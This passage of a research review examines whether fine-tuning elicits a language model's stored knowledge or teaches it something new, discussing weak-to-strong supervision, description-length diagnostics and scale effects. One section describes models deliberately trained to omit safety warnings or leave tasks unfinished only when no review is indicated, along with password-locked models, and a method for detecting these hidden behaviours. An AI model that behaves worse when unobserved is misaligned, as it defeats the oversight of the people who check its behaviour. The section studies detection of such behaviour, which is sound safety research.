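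The index may also leave out part of the training data. OLMoTrace covers every stage of training, but a search of the pretraining text alone would have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles. Searching only a sample of the text can also miss matches. Spiesberger and colleagues found no equivalents of the problems in MuSR, another reasoning benchmark, but they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. If a problem had ten copies scattered at random through the corpus, a 1% sample would miss all of them 90% of the time, and even with 100 copies it would miss them all 37% of the time.

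### Evidence of presence and of absence

Finding a document that states the fact or explains the method in full is strong evidence that knowledge was present, if the model trained on that document before the fine-tuning in question. A matching string is much weaker evidence. When a model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, OLMoTrace found that step word for word in the training data, but the match does not show that the model learned to solve the problem there. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found steps of the solution in documents that were not among the most influential.

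A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a match, because the knowledge may be in the corpus in another form or the model may have inferred it from related text. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they found no documents because they assumed the entity linking had probably failed. An empty result is more informative when the search is for a fact about someone with an unusual name, which has few possible wordings, than when it is for a skill such as calculating a slope. Researchers can estimate how often a search misses facts by running it on reworded versions of facts they know are in the corpus.

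Retraining without the matching documents is a stronger test, but it depends on the same search. Briakou and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on text meant to be entirely English. It still scored 17.3 when translating the four European languages into English. They attribute this partly to non-English text that their language detector missed.

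## Weak supervision when the student's pretraining is varied

Removing knowledge of the task from a strong model's pretraining corpus would directly test whether weak labels work by eliciting what the model already knows. So far, researchers have only approximated this test, using image models, partly trained language models and small simulations.

### How a weak-to-strong experiment works

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor is a small model that they first fine-tune on correct labels, and the student is the larger model that learns from its labels. Another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, provides a ceiling. The main measure is

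performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy on the same test. The result is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the weak labels work as well as correct ones.

Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows about the task. But the model can also learn new things from the correct labels, so the ceiling may include more than the model already knew.

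A student can also beat its supervisor by averaging out the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations for SciQ science questions. When they corrupted correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When equally accurate labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's features, the student could copy the supervisor's mistakes and improved on it very little. A student may therefore outperform its supervisor without drawing on prior knowledge of the task.

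### A student that never saw class labels

To address pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Burns and colleagues froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on their activations, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. AlexNet alone scored 56.6%.

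| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although their pretraining included no examples of anyone classifying images. Weak supervision can therefore work without that kind of leakage.

The experiment does not show what happens when the student lacks the relevant knowledge. Because the networks were frozen, the classifier could only reweight visual features from pretraining, and the results with correct labels show that those features already separated the categories fairly well. The students had learned what the objects look like but not their names. A stricter control would test, for example, whether AlexNet's labels could teach a student pretrained without any pictures of dogs to tell breeds apart.

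The share of the gap recovered can also mislead when pretraining varies. ViT-B/8 was the more accurate of the two students but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher.

In one language experiment, Burns and colleagues changed what the student had read. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Before weak supervision, they trained the student on the conversations and responses without the preference labels. This increased the performance gap recovered by about 10–20%, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. They suggest that the text made the task more salient to the student. But some responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could also have learned from them what a good answer looks like.

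The pretraining corpus was known to contain material relevant to the chess puzzles, namely games between players rated 1800 or higher. Yet students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning, so weak labels can evidently hide a model's knowledge as well as bring it out.

### How good a start the student needs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pretraining is what allows a language model to surpass its supervisor. In their simplified mathematical model, each input is a list of d random numbers. The inputs vary most along one direction, v, which represents the main concept a model can learn from unlabelled data. The correct answer depends on the input's position along another direction, v*, which represents the true task. The key quantity is the alignment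 between them,

ρ = |v · v*|

Both directions have length 1, so ρ is 1 if they are the same and 0 if the main direction in the data carries no information about the task.

Pretraining estimates v from unlabelled inputs, and the student starts from that estimate. It then learns from the labels of a supervisor whose direction only partly matches the task.

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, whose alignment with the task is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that such a student learns almost nothing about a sufficiently hard task, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. It therefore does worse than any supervisor that is reliably better than chance.

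Pretraining helps if it brings the student's alignment with the task above a threshold, τ. Above τ, training moves the student towards the true direction until the supervisor's systematic errors stop progress. Since pretraining only estimates v, ρ must be somewhat higher than τ.

The proofs cover random starts and starts above the threshold, but not everything in between. Their bounds are also very conservative. For three example functions, they guarantee success only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true direction (an alignment above 0.99). In simulations, the favourable region extended to about 50 degrees (an alignment of about 0.64).

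Simulated students that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat their supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 did. But the supervisor's alignment was 0.5, so the successful students were already closer to the truth than their supervisor before fine-tuning. A simulation in which the student started at 0.4 is more informative, because that student began worse than its supervisor and overtook it when the learning rate was suitable. The threshold for beating the supervisor therefore depends on how the student is fine-tuned as well as on its pretraining.

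Yao and colleagues discuss several theories in which a larger student that starts from random weights, with no pretraining, still surpasses its supervisor, for example because training stops before the student has learned the supervisor's errors. They consider these results compatible with their own, which concern hard tasks and the conditions under which language models learn.

### Hundreds of partly trained students

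To test the idea on real models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. Students learned to choose the more harmless of two responses to a user in one dataset, and the more helpful in the other. The supervisor labelled 4,000 examples per dataset, and every student trained on them once.

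The students with the least pretraining did worse than their supervisors. Accuracy improved with more pretraining and eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation. This happened in both model families and on both datasets.

For Pythia, the failures occurred in roughly the first 15 checkpoints. These cover less than 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. The supervisors had finished pretraining. Most of the failing students had barely begun to learn English, so it is unsurprising that they could not judge which response was more helpful.

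Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's last layer, using correct labels. Across the first 50 checkpoints, they compared probe accuracy with the student's accuracy after weak supervision. For Pythia on harmlessness, R² was 0.90, so probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. R² was 0.66 for Pythia on helpfulness, and 0.56 and 0.44 for OLMo on the two tasks.

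The paper concludes that probes predict success better than ordinary evaluation loss does. This holds clearly for Pythia, where the loss gave an R² of 0.26 on harmlessness and 0.37 on helpfulness. For OLMo on helpfulness, the loss did as well as the probe, with an R² of 0.45.

The strong link (R² = 0.90) is less surprising than it looks, because both accuracies rise steeply early in pretraining and any two measures that do so will be correlated. According to the main text, the students were also frozen models with a trained linear layer on top. If so, the probe and the student were nearly the same classifier, except that the probe was trained on correct labels and the student on weak ones.

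A more basic limit is that checkpoints differ in how much pretraining the model has had, not in whether its corpus contained the task knowledge. A later checkpoint has seen more examples of helpful answers, but it has also learned more about grammar, facts and how conversations go. Any of these might explain why it learns better from weak labels.

### Simulated students with known prior knowledge

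Outside language models, some studies set the student's prior knowledge exactly. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which the student must do at least as well as its supervisor. If the pretrained features are rich enough to express the true task, and the student chooses the best fit to the weak labels from a suitable (convex) set of functions, then

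student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

with all three measured as average squared differences. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and the student's answers differ from the supervisor's by 4, the student's error is at most 6. The more the student fails to imitate its supervisor, the more it gains. If its features cannot express the task, some of the disagreement may be the student's own mistakes, and the guarantee weakens.

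Charikar and colleagues tested weak supervision with small networks pretrained on invented regression tasks. An eight-layer student and a two-layer supervisor each learned features from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples per task. On 100 new tasks, the student beat its supervisor by almost exactly the amount by which the two disagreed. When the researchers cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, the student did worse than its supervisor, because the simpler network learned better features from so little data.

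This is the closest existing case to varying what the student knows. But it reduced the amount of pretraining for both the student and the supervisor, without removing any particular knowledge.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose pretraining has narrowed the target direction to a smaller space (128 dimensions instead of 1,024 in their simulation) but has not identified the direction itself. With weak labels, suitable parts of the network reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target within 10,000 steps. In the theory, the number of examples needed depends on the size of the smaller space, not the full one. Every simulated student had this partial knowledge, so the simulation does not show how much weak labels would have achieved without it.

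Weak supervision can also combine elicitation with new learning. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a theory in which the student has learned a hard, general skill in pretraining that its supervisor lacks. The supervisor has a specialised skill that the student lacks but can learn from the labels. The student ends up with both skills and does better than its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also studies weak-to-strong gains in language models in terms of complementary knowledge.

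### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have pretrained two language models on corpora that differ only in the task knowledge they contain and then given both the same weak labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes an experiment that varied the supervisor's pretraining instead. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) pretrained 150 small supervisors on molecules for between 1 and 50 epochs (passes through the data) and used the same student with all of them.

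Planted facts would allow a clean version of this experiment. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models of Wei and colleagues are a suitable pair because one was trained on planted biographies and the other was not. The supervisor could be a 1-billion-parameter *Hubble* model also trained on the biographies. Researchers would fine-tune it on correct labels to judge whether statements about some of the people are true, then have it label statements about a second group. They would train both larger models on those labels and test all three models on a third group.

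Labels about one person reveal little about another, and the score of the twin pretrained without the biographies would show how much they do reveal. If the student pretrained on the biographies beat its supervisor on the third group while the twin stayed near chance, the weak labels must have elicited facts the student had already stored. Some planted passages appeared far more often than others, so the same test could also show how well a model must know a fact before weak labels can elicit it.

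Skills are harder to test because the student can learn them from the labels. One test would be to train LittleLearner and its unfiltered twin to judge solutions to Grade 8 problems, using the same supervisor's labels. If only the twin surpassed the supervisor, that would be good evidence that prior knowledge was necessary, provided that LittleLearner didn't fail because of unfamiliar notation. If both models surpassed the supervisor, doing so would not be a reliable sign of elicitation for that skill.

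Both students would need the same labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows, for a simple class of learners, that a supervisor's usefulness depends on how its errors relate to the way the student learns, so two equally accurate supervisors could have different effects. Researchers should also test each student before fine-tuning, because the chess results show that weak labels can lower a score. A third copy, trained on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, would help show how much the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters.

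The students could be smaller than GPT-4. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B.

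## How well diagnostics sort elicitation from new learning

Researchers have proposed several diagnostics of whether a fine-tuning gain is elicitation or new learning, but they have rarely tried them on models whose prior knowledge they had fixed. The controlled experiments can be used to test these diagnostics because the right answer is known in each. Most of the diagnostics measure something simple, such as how many examples a model needs. Excess description length (EDL) is more elaborate and measures how much information a model takes from its examples.

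### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues start from the model's loss on each answer, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gives the correct answer a probability of p. A probability of 25% means a loss of 2 bits, and 93% means about 0.1 bits. For a model fine-tuned on n examples,

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new test examples.

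The name comes from a thought experiment about compression. Alice has a set of questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so answers the model assigns high probability take few bits. Both then train their copies on that answer before she sends the next one. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses. Encoding n new answers with the final model would still take n × L bits, and subtracting this from the total length gives the information that training has moved into the model.

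Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and its final loss is 0.1 bits. If the loss is 2 bits on the first example and 0.1 on all the others, the losses add up to 11.9 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.1, the sum is 105 bits and the EDL is 95. Both models reach the same final loss, but the second took 50 times as much information from the examples.

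A single low EDL is weak evidence of elicitation, because a model that has barely begun to learn also has a low EDL. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL per example changes with dataset size. The table shows EDL per example for the same two loss curves, with training stopped after 10 or 100 examples.

| Loss curve | EDL per example, 10 examples | EDL per example, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
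| Drops after the first example | 0.19 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Falls evenly | 0.11 bits | 0.95 bits |

In elicitation, EDL per example should fall from the start, since further examples add little. In new learning, it should rise at first.

### How learning an answer format imitates elicitation

Donoway and colleagues use five toy cases to explain what EDL measures. If the labels are random, EDL is about zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps it with new examples. A model can also learn something new and important about rare cases with hardly any effect on EDL, because a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits.

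One example can be enough for elicitation. If a model could handle a task in eight equally likely ways, and only one gives "yes" as the first answer, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 1/8. Its loss on an example answered "yes" is then 3 bits, and the example rules out the other seven ways. Something similar may happen with a question like "What is 2 + 2?", where "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable replies until an example shows which kind the task requires.

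On tasks made up of many separate concepts, EDL per example rises and then falls as the dataset grows. While most concepts are still new, each example helps the model more than the last. Once the model has seen nearly all of them, further examples are redundant. With 100 equally common concepts, the peak comes at about 180 examples. An evaluator who tried only larger datasets would see only the fall and could mistake it for elicitation.

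Unfamiliar answer formats cause the same mistake with small datasets. Suppose a task requires replies of the form "The answer is X", and this format adds 5 bits to the loss on the first example, 4 on the second, and so on down to zero on the sixth. The skill itself is also new to the model, and the loss from lacking it falls linearly from 2 bits to zero over 1,000 examples. EDL per example is then about 1.5 bits with 10 examples, 0.25 with 100 and 1.0 with 1,000. An evaluator with only 100 examples would see EDL per example falling, as it does in elicitation, even though the model still has 90% of the skill to learn.

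Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. This is easy for a multiple-choice letter but harder for a proof or a program, where form and content are mixed.

EDL also depends on training settings. With the same model and data, a lower learning rate usually raises EDL because the loss falls more slowly. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning experiments that caused much of the dispute about elicitation. EDL also tracks loss, which can improve without accuracy improving. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from a stronger model improved the loss of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but their reasoning scores barely rose or even fell. The 32-billion-parameter version improved substantially.

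### Experiments with few bits and few parameters

The companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large share of the model's best performance. The pattern held in several model families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

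Donoway and colleagues had to assume what most of these models already knew. The developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, for example, have not published their pretraining text. In one experiment, they partly controlled prior knowledge by teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before measuring EDL on the target task. They report that this changed the learning pattern into the elicitation pattern and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels as a check, EDL fell to nearly zero.

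The models certainly had the skill after the extra training, but it is less certain that they lacked it before, except perhaps for TinyStories-1B, which probably learned mainly from simple children's stories. The skill also came from this extra training rather than from pretraining, which may matter because Deeb and Roger found that unlearning removed facts taught by fine-tuning more thoroughly than facts from pretraining.

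In the earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others limited the number of trainable parameters instead of counting bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and leaving the rest unchanged recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands.

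A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to store a large body of new facts, so gains on tasks that need such facts must draw heavily on what the model already contained. But it is more than enough to store an answer format or a shortcut such as always choosing the longest option. The models were ordinary pretrained ones, so their prior knowledge was assumed. The result would be stronger evidence of elicitation if training the same few parameters had failed to help a model that lacked the knowledge.

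Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by leaving out safety warnings, only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Five matched controls always behaved well. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten prompting attacks. They then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 examples of open misbehaviour, updating only a random subset of the parameters.

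With 5% of the parameters changed, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. When too few parameters were changed, neither model learned the behaviour, and when too many were changed, both did. The best fraction was usually 3–10%, but it was 10–50% for laziness, the habit of leaving a task unfinished. In a comparison across all five behaviours at 5%, even the model with hidden laziness struggled to learn laziness.

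These models had known training histories, but the experiment tests their tendencies rather than their knowledge. A control model that always gives safety warnings is still capable of omitting one. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, but their results suggest that no single parameter budget will work for every task.

### Scoring four diagnostics

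The table below gives a controlled case, where available, for each of the four cells introduced at the start. A diagnostic's verdict is "elicited" if its sign of elicitation (few examples, returning facts, small EDL or early successes) is present, and "learned" if it is absent. Researchers controlled whether the model already had the knowledge in every case except the one marked as assumed.

| Diagnostic | Present, called elicited: correct | Present, called learned: error | Absent, called elicited: error | Absent, called learned: correct |
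|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples suffice | Password-locked models | Biographies in one fixed form | Filtered medicine, judged by loss | Filtered biology |
| Untouched facts return | Varied biographies | Biographies in one fixed form | Tested, no clear error found | Invented birthdays |
| Description length is small | Multiplication taught beforehand | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | The same task without those lessons, absence assumed |
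| Many attempts already succeed | Word problems with 2–10 operations | Locked models that produce random tokens | Grade 8 problems for LittleLearner | Shortcuts in an invented rule system |

Needing few examples is a good sign that a model already had an ability, but the result also depends on the quality of the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's ability to criticise code, then tried to recover it by fine-tuning. Training on reference critiques left the model far below its known ceiling, while training on critiques from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it up to that ceiling. An evaluator with only the reference critiques would have underestimated what the model could do.

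The test with untouched facts has performed best so far on models that lack the knowledge. However, the evidence comes from a single set of facts, the invented birthdays used by Deeb and Roger, and the test is not suited to skills.

This test can be inconclusive for real facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the identifier codes of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for genes. They also tested it on 379 other terms whose codes it had initially got wrong. Over 20 passes through the training data, the model gave the right code at least once for 5.8% of these terms. It may never have stored the other codes, or it may have stored them in a form that this training could not reach. Nobody outside Meta can search the model's pretraining corpus, so the result can't be placed in any of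 the four cells.

Sampling many answers from a model is better for predicting how easily it will learn something than for showing where its knowledge came from. In the same study, the researchers trained the model on 800 codes for medical signs and symptoms. They counted a code as latent knowledge if the model produced it at least once in 50 attempts before this training. The model would rarely do so by luck, because the vocabulary has almost 19,000 codes. It learned 98.4% of the latent codes, in 2.9 passes on average, and 69.7% of the others, in 11.4 passes. Some of the others may have been in the pretraining text, and it would be wrong to call those new learning.

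Allowing more attempts does not always reveal a behaviour. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that are merely rare, which appear if a model makes enough attempts, from behaviours behind "barriers", which require a series of unlikely steps and may never appear within a practical number of attempts. The opposite error is also possible, as when LittleLearner solved some Grade 8 problems despite its filtered corpus.

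Nobody appears to have published a test of EDL on planted facts or filtered corpora, so both kinds of error remain unmeasured. The table's other cases come from different models, subjects and training methods, and most cells contain one example chosen for its clarity. These cases show which mistakes a diagnostic can make but not how often it makes them. To compare error rates, researchers would have to apply all four diagnostics to the same pairs of models, with many facts or skills in each pair.

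### Stored biographies that look absent

Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model had stored the invented biographies, but fine-tuning could extract few of the facts. The biographies therefore look absent from the pretraining text when judged by how many fine-tuning examples are needed and whether facts left out of fine-tuning return.

EDL would probably not correct the mistake. If all 263 companies are equally common, a model that cannot connect a name with an employer has a loss of about 8 bits on each employer question. It has this loss on every new person during the first pass of fine-tuning and on the test people at the end, so the two terms of the formula cancel, apart from a few bits for learning the format and the list of companies. A model that had never read the biographies would give the same result, because the employers are random. EDL would therefore be near zero for both models, and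 there would be no real gain on the test people to explain.

Knowledge that fine-tuning can extract would also produce a small EDL, but accuracy would rise sharply. For independent facts, then, the cases differ mainly in the rise in accuracy, and EDL does little to distinguish them. Researchers could get a more informative EDL by testing the same facts in new wordings. Teaching a model 1,000 random employers would then take about 8,000 bits, while eliciting them might take a few bits.

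The completion test does reveal these facts, but an evaluator can use it only with the original text or a good guess at its wording.

### Easy new tasks that look elicited

Suppose a company decides that part codes beginning with a vowel are urgent and all others are not. No pretraining corpus contains this rule. A model that can already recognise vowels might learn it from about five examples, with a loss of roughly 1 bit on each while it is still guessing. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to nearly 100%.

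This would count as elicitation on all four diagnostics. Five examples are enough, accuracy also rises on codes the model has not seen, and EDL is only about 5 bits. Because there are only two possible answers, the model would also have given the right one at least once in ten attempts on almost every code before fine-tuning. The classification is only partly right, because the model already knew what a vowel is but had to learn the rule. A small EDL shows only that the rule is simple for a model with this background.

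Controlled and partly controlled experiments contain milder versions of this error. For example, Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model relearned quickly, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored higher on biology after training on false statements. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the investigators trained on a single example because they expected this to improve ordinary models less, but an ordinary model still improved, which made them less confident in the method.

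The harm done by mistaking new learning for elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. If five examples can get a model to show a dangerous ability, whether the examples taught the ability or elicited it matters little for assessing misuse. The distinction matters more in research on weak supervision, where a student model that quickly learned an easy rule from its supervisor's labels would seem to have known the rule already.

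Comparing two models on the same task avoids part of the problem, because task difficulty is the same for both. The 10- to 100-fold reduction after lessons in multiplication comes from such a comparison. It does not provide a cutoff for other tasks, since teaching an easy rule may take fewer bits than eliciting a complicated skill. Researchers could check whether this happens by inventing rules of increasing difficulty, pretraining one model on text that uses them and another on text that does not, and measuring EDL as both learn each rule.

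## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

Controlled experiments mostly use small models because answering one question takes several training runs. Allen-Zhu and Li's main biography model has 124 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' reasoning model has 100 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are much larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. But OpenAI trained its two open-weight models on trillions of tokens, according to their model card, *gpt oss*.

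### Differences that could matter

| Difference in a large commercial model | Likely effect on the small-model result |
|---|---|
| More parameters | The model stores more facts, but may not recall a larger share of them. |
| More tokens | Common facts become easier to learn. Rare facts have to compete with more unrelated text. |
| More varied wording | Facts become easier to extract, so the failure in the fixed biographies should shrink. |
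| More training stages | Practice with questions can improve recall, while fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage it. |
| Skills that appear only at scale | The model may reason its way to a fact it cannot recall directly, or infer knowledge that a filter removed. |

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu defends small synthetic experiments by comparing them to the frictionless planes of physics, which reveal basic principles because they leave out complications. Ordinary pretraining at a scale universities can afford is often too noisy to reveal such principles. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

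None of those models could do a simple two-step task. They read the birth years of three people, then read that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models could only guess the second group's birth years. But small models learn longer chains of steps when their training text contains enough suitable examples, so a skill that seems to need a large model may need only better data.

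Allen-Zhu also found that several differences between network designs on synthetic tasks reappeared in ordinary pretraining, including preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. This supports using small models to compare designs, but it doesn't test whether a model can extract what it has stored.

The opposing view is that clean synthetic text creates failures that ordinary text would prevent. In Allen-Zhu and Li's own celebrity experiment, varied text about some people made facts about others extractable, which supports this view.

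### How many facts a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li extended the biographies to as many as 20 million people in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They calculated how many bits it takes to specify all the facts, then estimated from each model's predictions how many of those bits it had stored:

capacity = bits of knowledge stored / number of parameters

When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, capacity was about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, it was about 1 bit. The 2-bit figure held for models of different sizes and shapes, and for biographies that a Llama model had rewritten 40 times each. From this, the paper predicts that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than its estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

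These figures rule out lack of space as the cause of the extraction failure in Part 3.1. The names and attributes of 100,000 people come to roughly 6 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the main model could store about 20 times that much.

However, the larger runs do not show whether the failure persists at scale. For the main dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li used new wording and a new sentence order each time a biography appeared, and models in the smaller experiment could already extract facts from such varied text. Capacity also measures how well a model predicts the facts in its training text, so it can be high even when the model cannot answer questions about them.

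The same study suggests that clean synthetic text can make facts look easier to store than they are. Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for those facts was 20 times lower than in a run with the same number of exposures and no junk. It was still 3 times lower than in that run with 300 exposures, and 1.3 times lower with 1,000. Starting every useful text with a special marker, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Facts that are rare on the web may therefore be harder to store than the biography runs imply, even though varied wording makes facts easier to extract.

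### The extraction failure in larger pretrained models

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024), Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for the failure in Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. They continued pretraining the models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which the models had probably not seen. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the films and tested them on 256 other films. This is close to the biography design, except that these models had already learned from ordinary text.

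The smaller model trained on the articles ten times, by which point it could predict them almost perfectly. The larger model trained on them five times. The table shows how many test questions each model answered exactly right.

| Condition | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the articles | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After training on the articles and fine-tuning on questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
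| Original model with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Training on the articles closed about a third of the gap between the first and last rows for the smaller model and almost half for the larger one. Large pretrained models therefore show the same failure, but less severely than the biography model, which answered 9.7% of its questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned from web text how to extract facts through questions. The larger model's result suggests that the failure may shrink with size, but that model also started with more knowledge of the films, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

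Some sentences in the articles don't name the film they describe, just as most sentences in the biographies use a pronoun, and this may make extraction harder. For example, the sentence saying that Jennifer Lame edited *Oppenheimer* doesn't name the film. Jiang and colleagues found that it helped to train the model on questions before the new articles. They trained it first on questions about other films, then on those questions together with the matching articles, and only then on the test articles. This raised the larger model's accuracy to 62.7%, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model stores facts in a more usable form if it is trained on questions early enough.

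### Stored and recalled facts in commercial models

The Wikipedia study by Calderon and colleagues offers a way to look for the same gap in models whose training text is secret. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not improve as much as storage, so the share of facts that the model had stored but could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40% of the total.

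Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Most of the rare facts were therefore in the model but were harder to recall.

The study supports the general finding from the biography experiments, that a model can store a fact without being able to use it, and extends it to much larger models. It does not show that the cause is the same. Obscure facts probably appear on the web in fewer wordings, but they also appear less often, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two without access to the training corpus. The study's definitions also widen the gap between stored and known facts, because its test for knowing a fact is stricter than its test for having stored it.

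Commercial models answered reversed questions much better than the biography models, which almost never found a person's name from the attributes. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts when asked in reverse and 82.9% when asked directly. But real text often states a fact in both directions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models also improved when some attributes came before the name. The commercial models may therefore do better because of their training text rather than their size.

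Reasoning before answering helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. It helped models answer correctly on far fewer of the facts they had not stored, at most 20%, which suggests that the models were mostly recalling answers rather than working them out.

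*Thinking to Recall* identifies two reasons for the improvement. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation. The rest seems to come from related facts that the model writes down as it reasons. The researchers made a short list of these facts, removed statements that gave the answer away, and gave the list to the model with reasoning turned off. This preserved most of the improvement at higher numbers of attempts. However, a false fact in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

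Allen-Zhu and Li did not let their models recite a person's biography to find the employer, which is similar to writing down related facts while reasoning. Their models' low score may therefore overstate how hard it would be for a current reasoning model to recall such facts. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts after reasoning.

### Predicting large training runs from small ones

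Developers routinely train small models to choose the training text for larger ones, so it matters to them whether small results carry over. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. It did in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Small models predicted the results on ARC-Easy with very little computation, but were almost useless for predicting those on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one size.

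Whether a small-model result holds for larger models can also depend on the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with a version that had more of the repeated text removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, reversed which corpus gave better results. They then ranked 23 corpora using small models and compared that ranking with one from larger models, whose settings were tuned separately for each corpus. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

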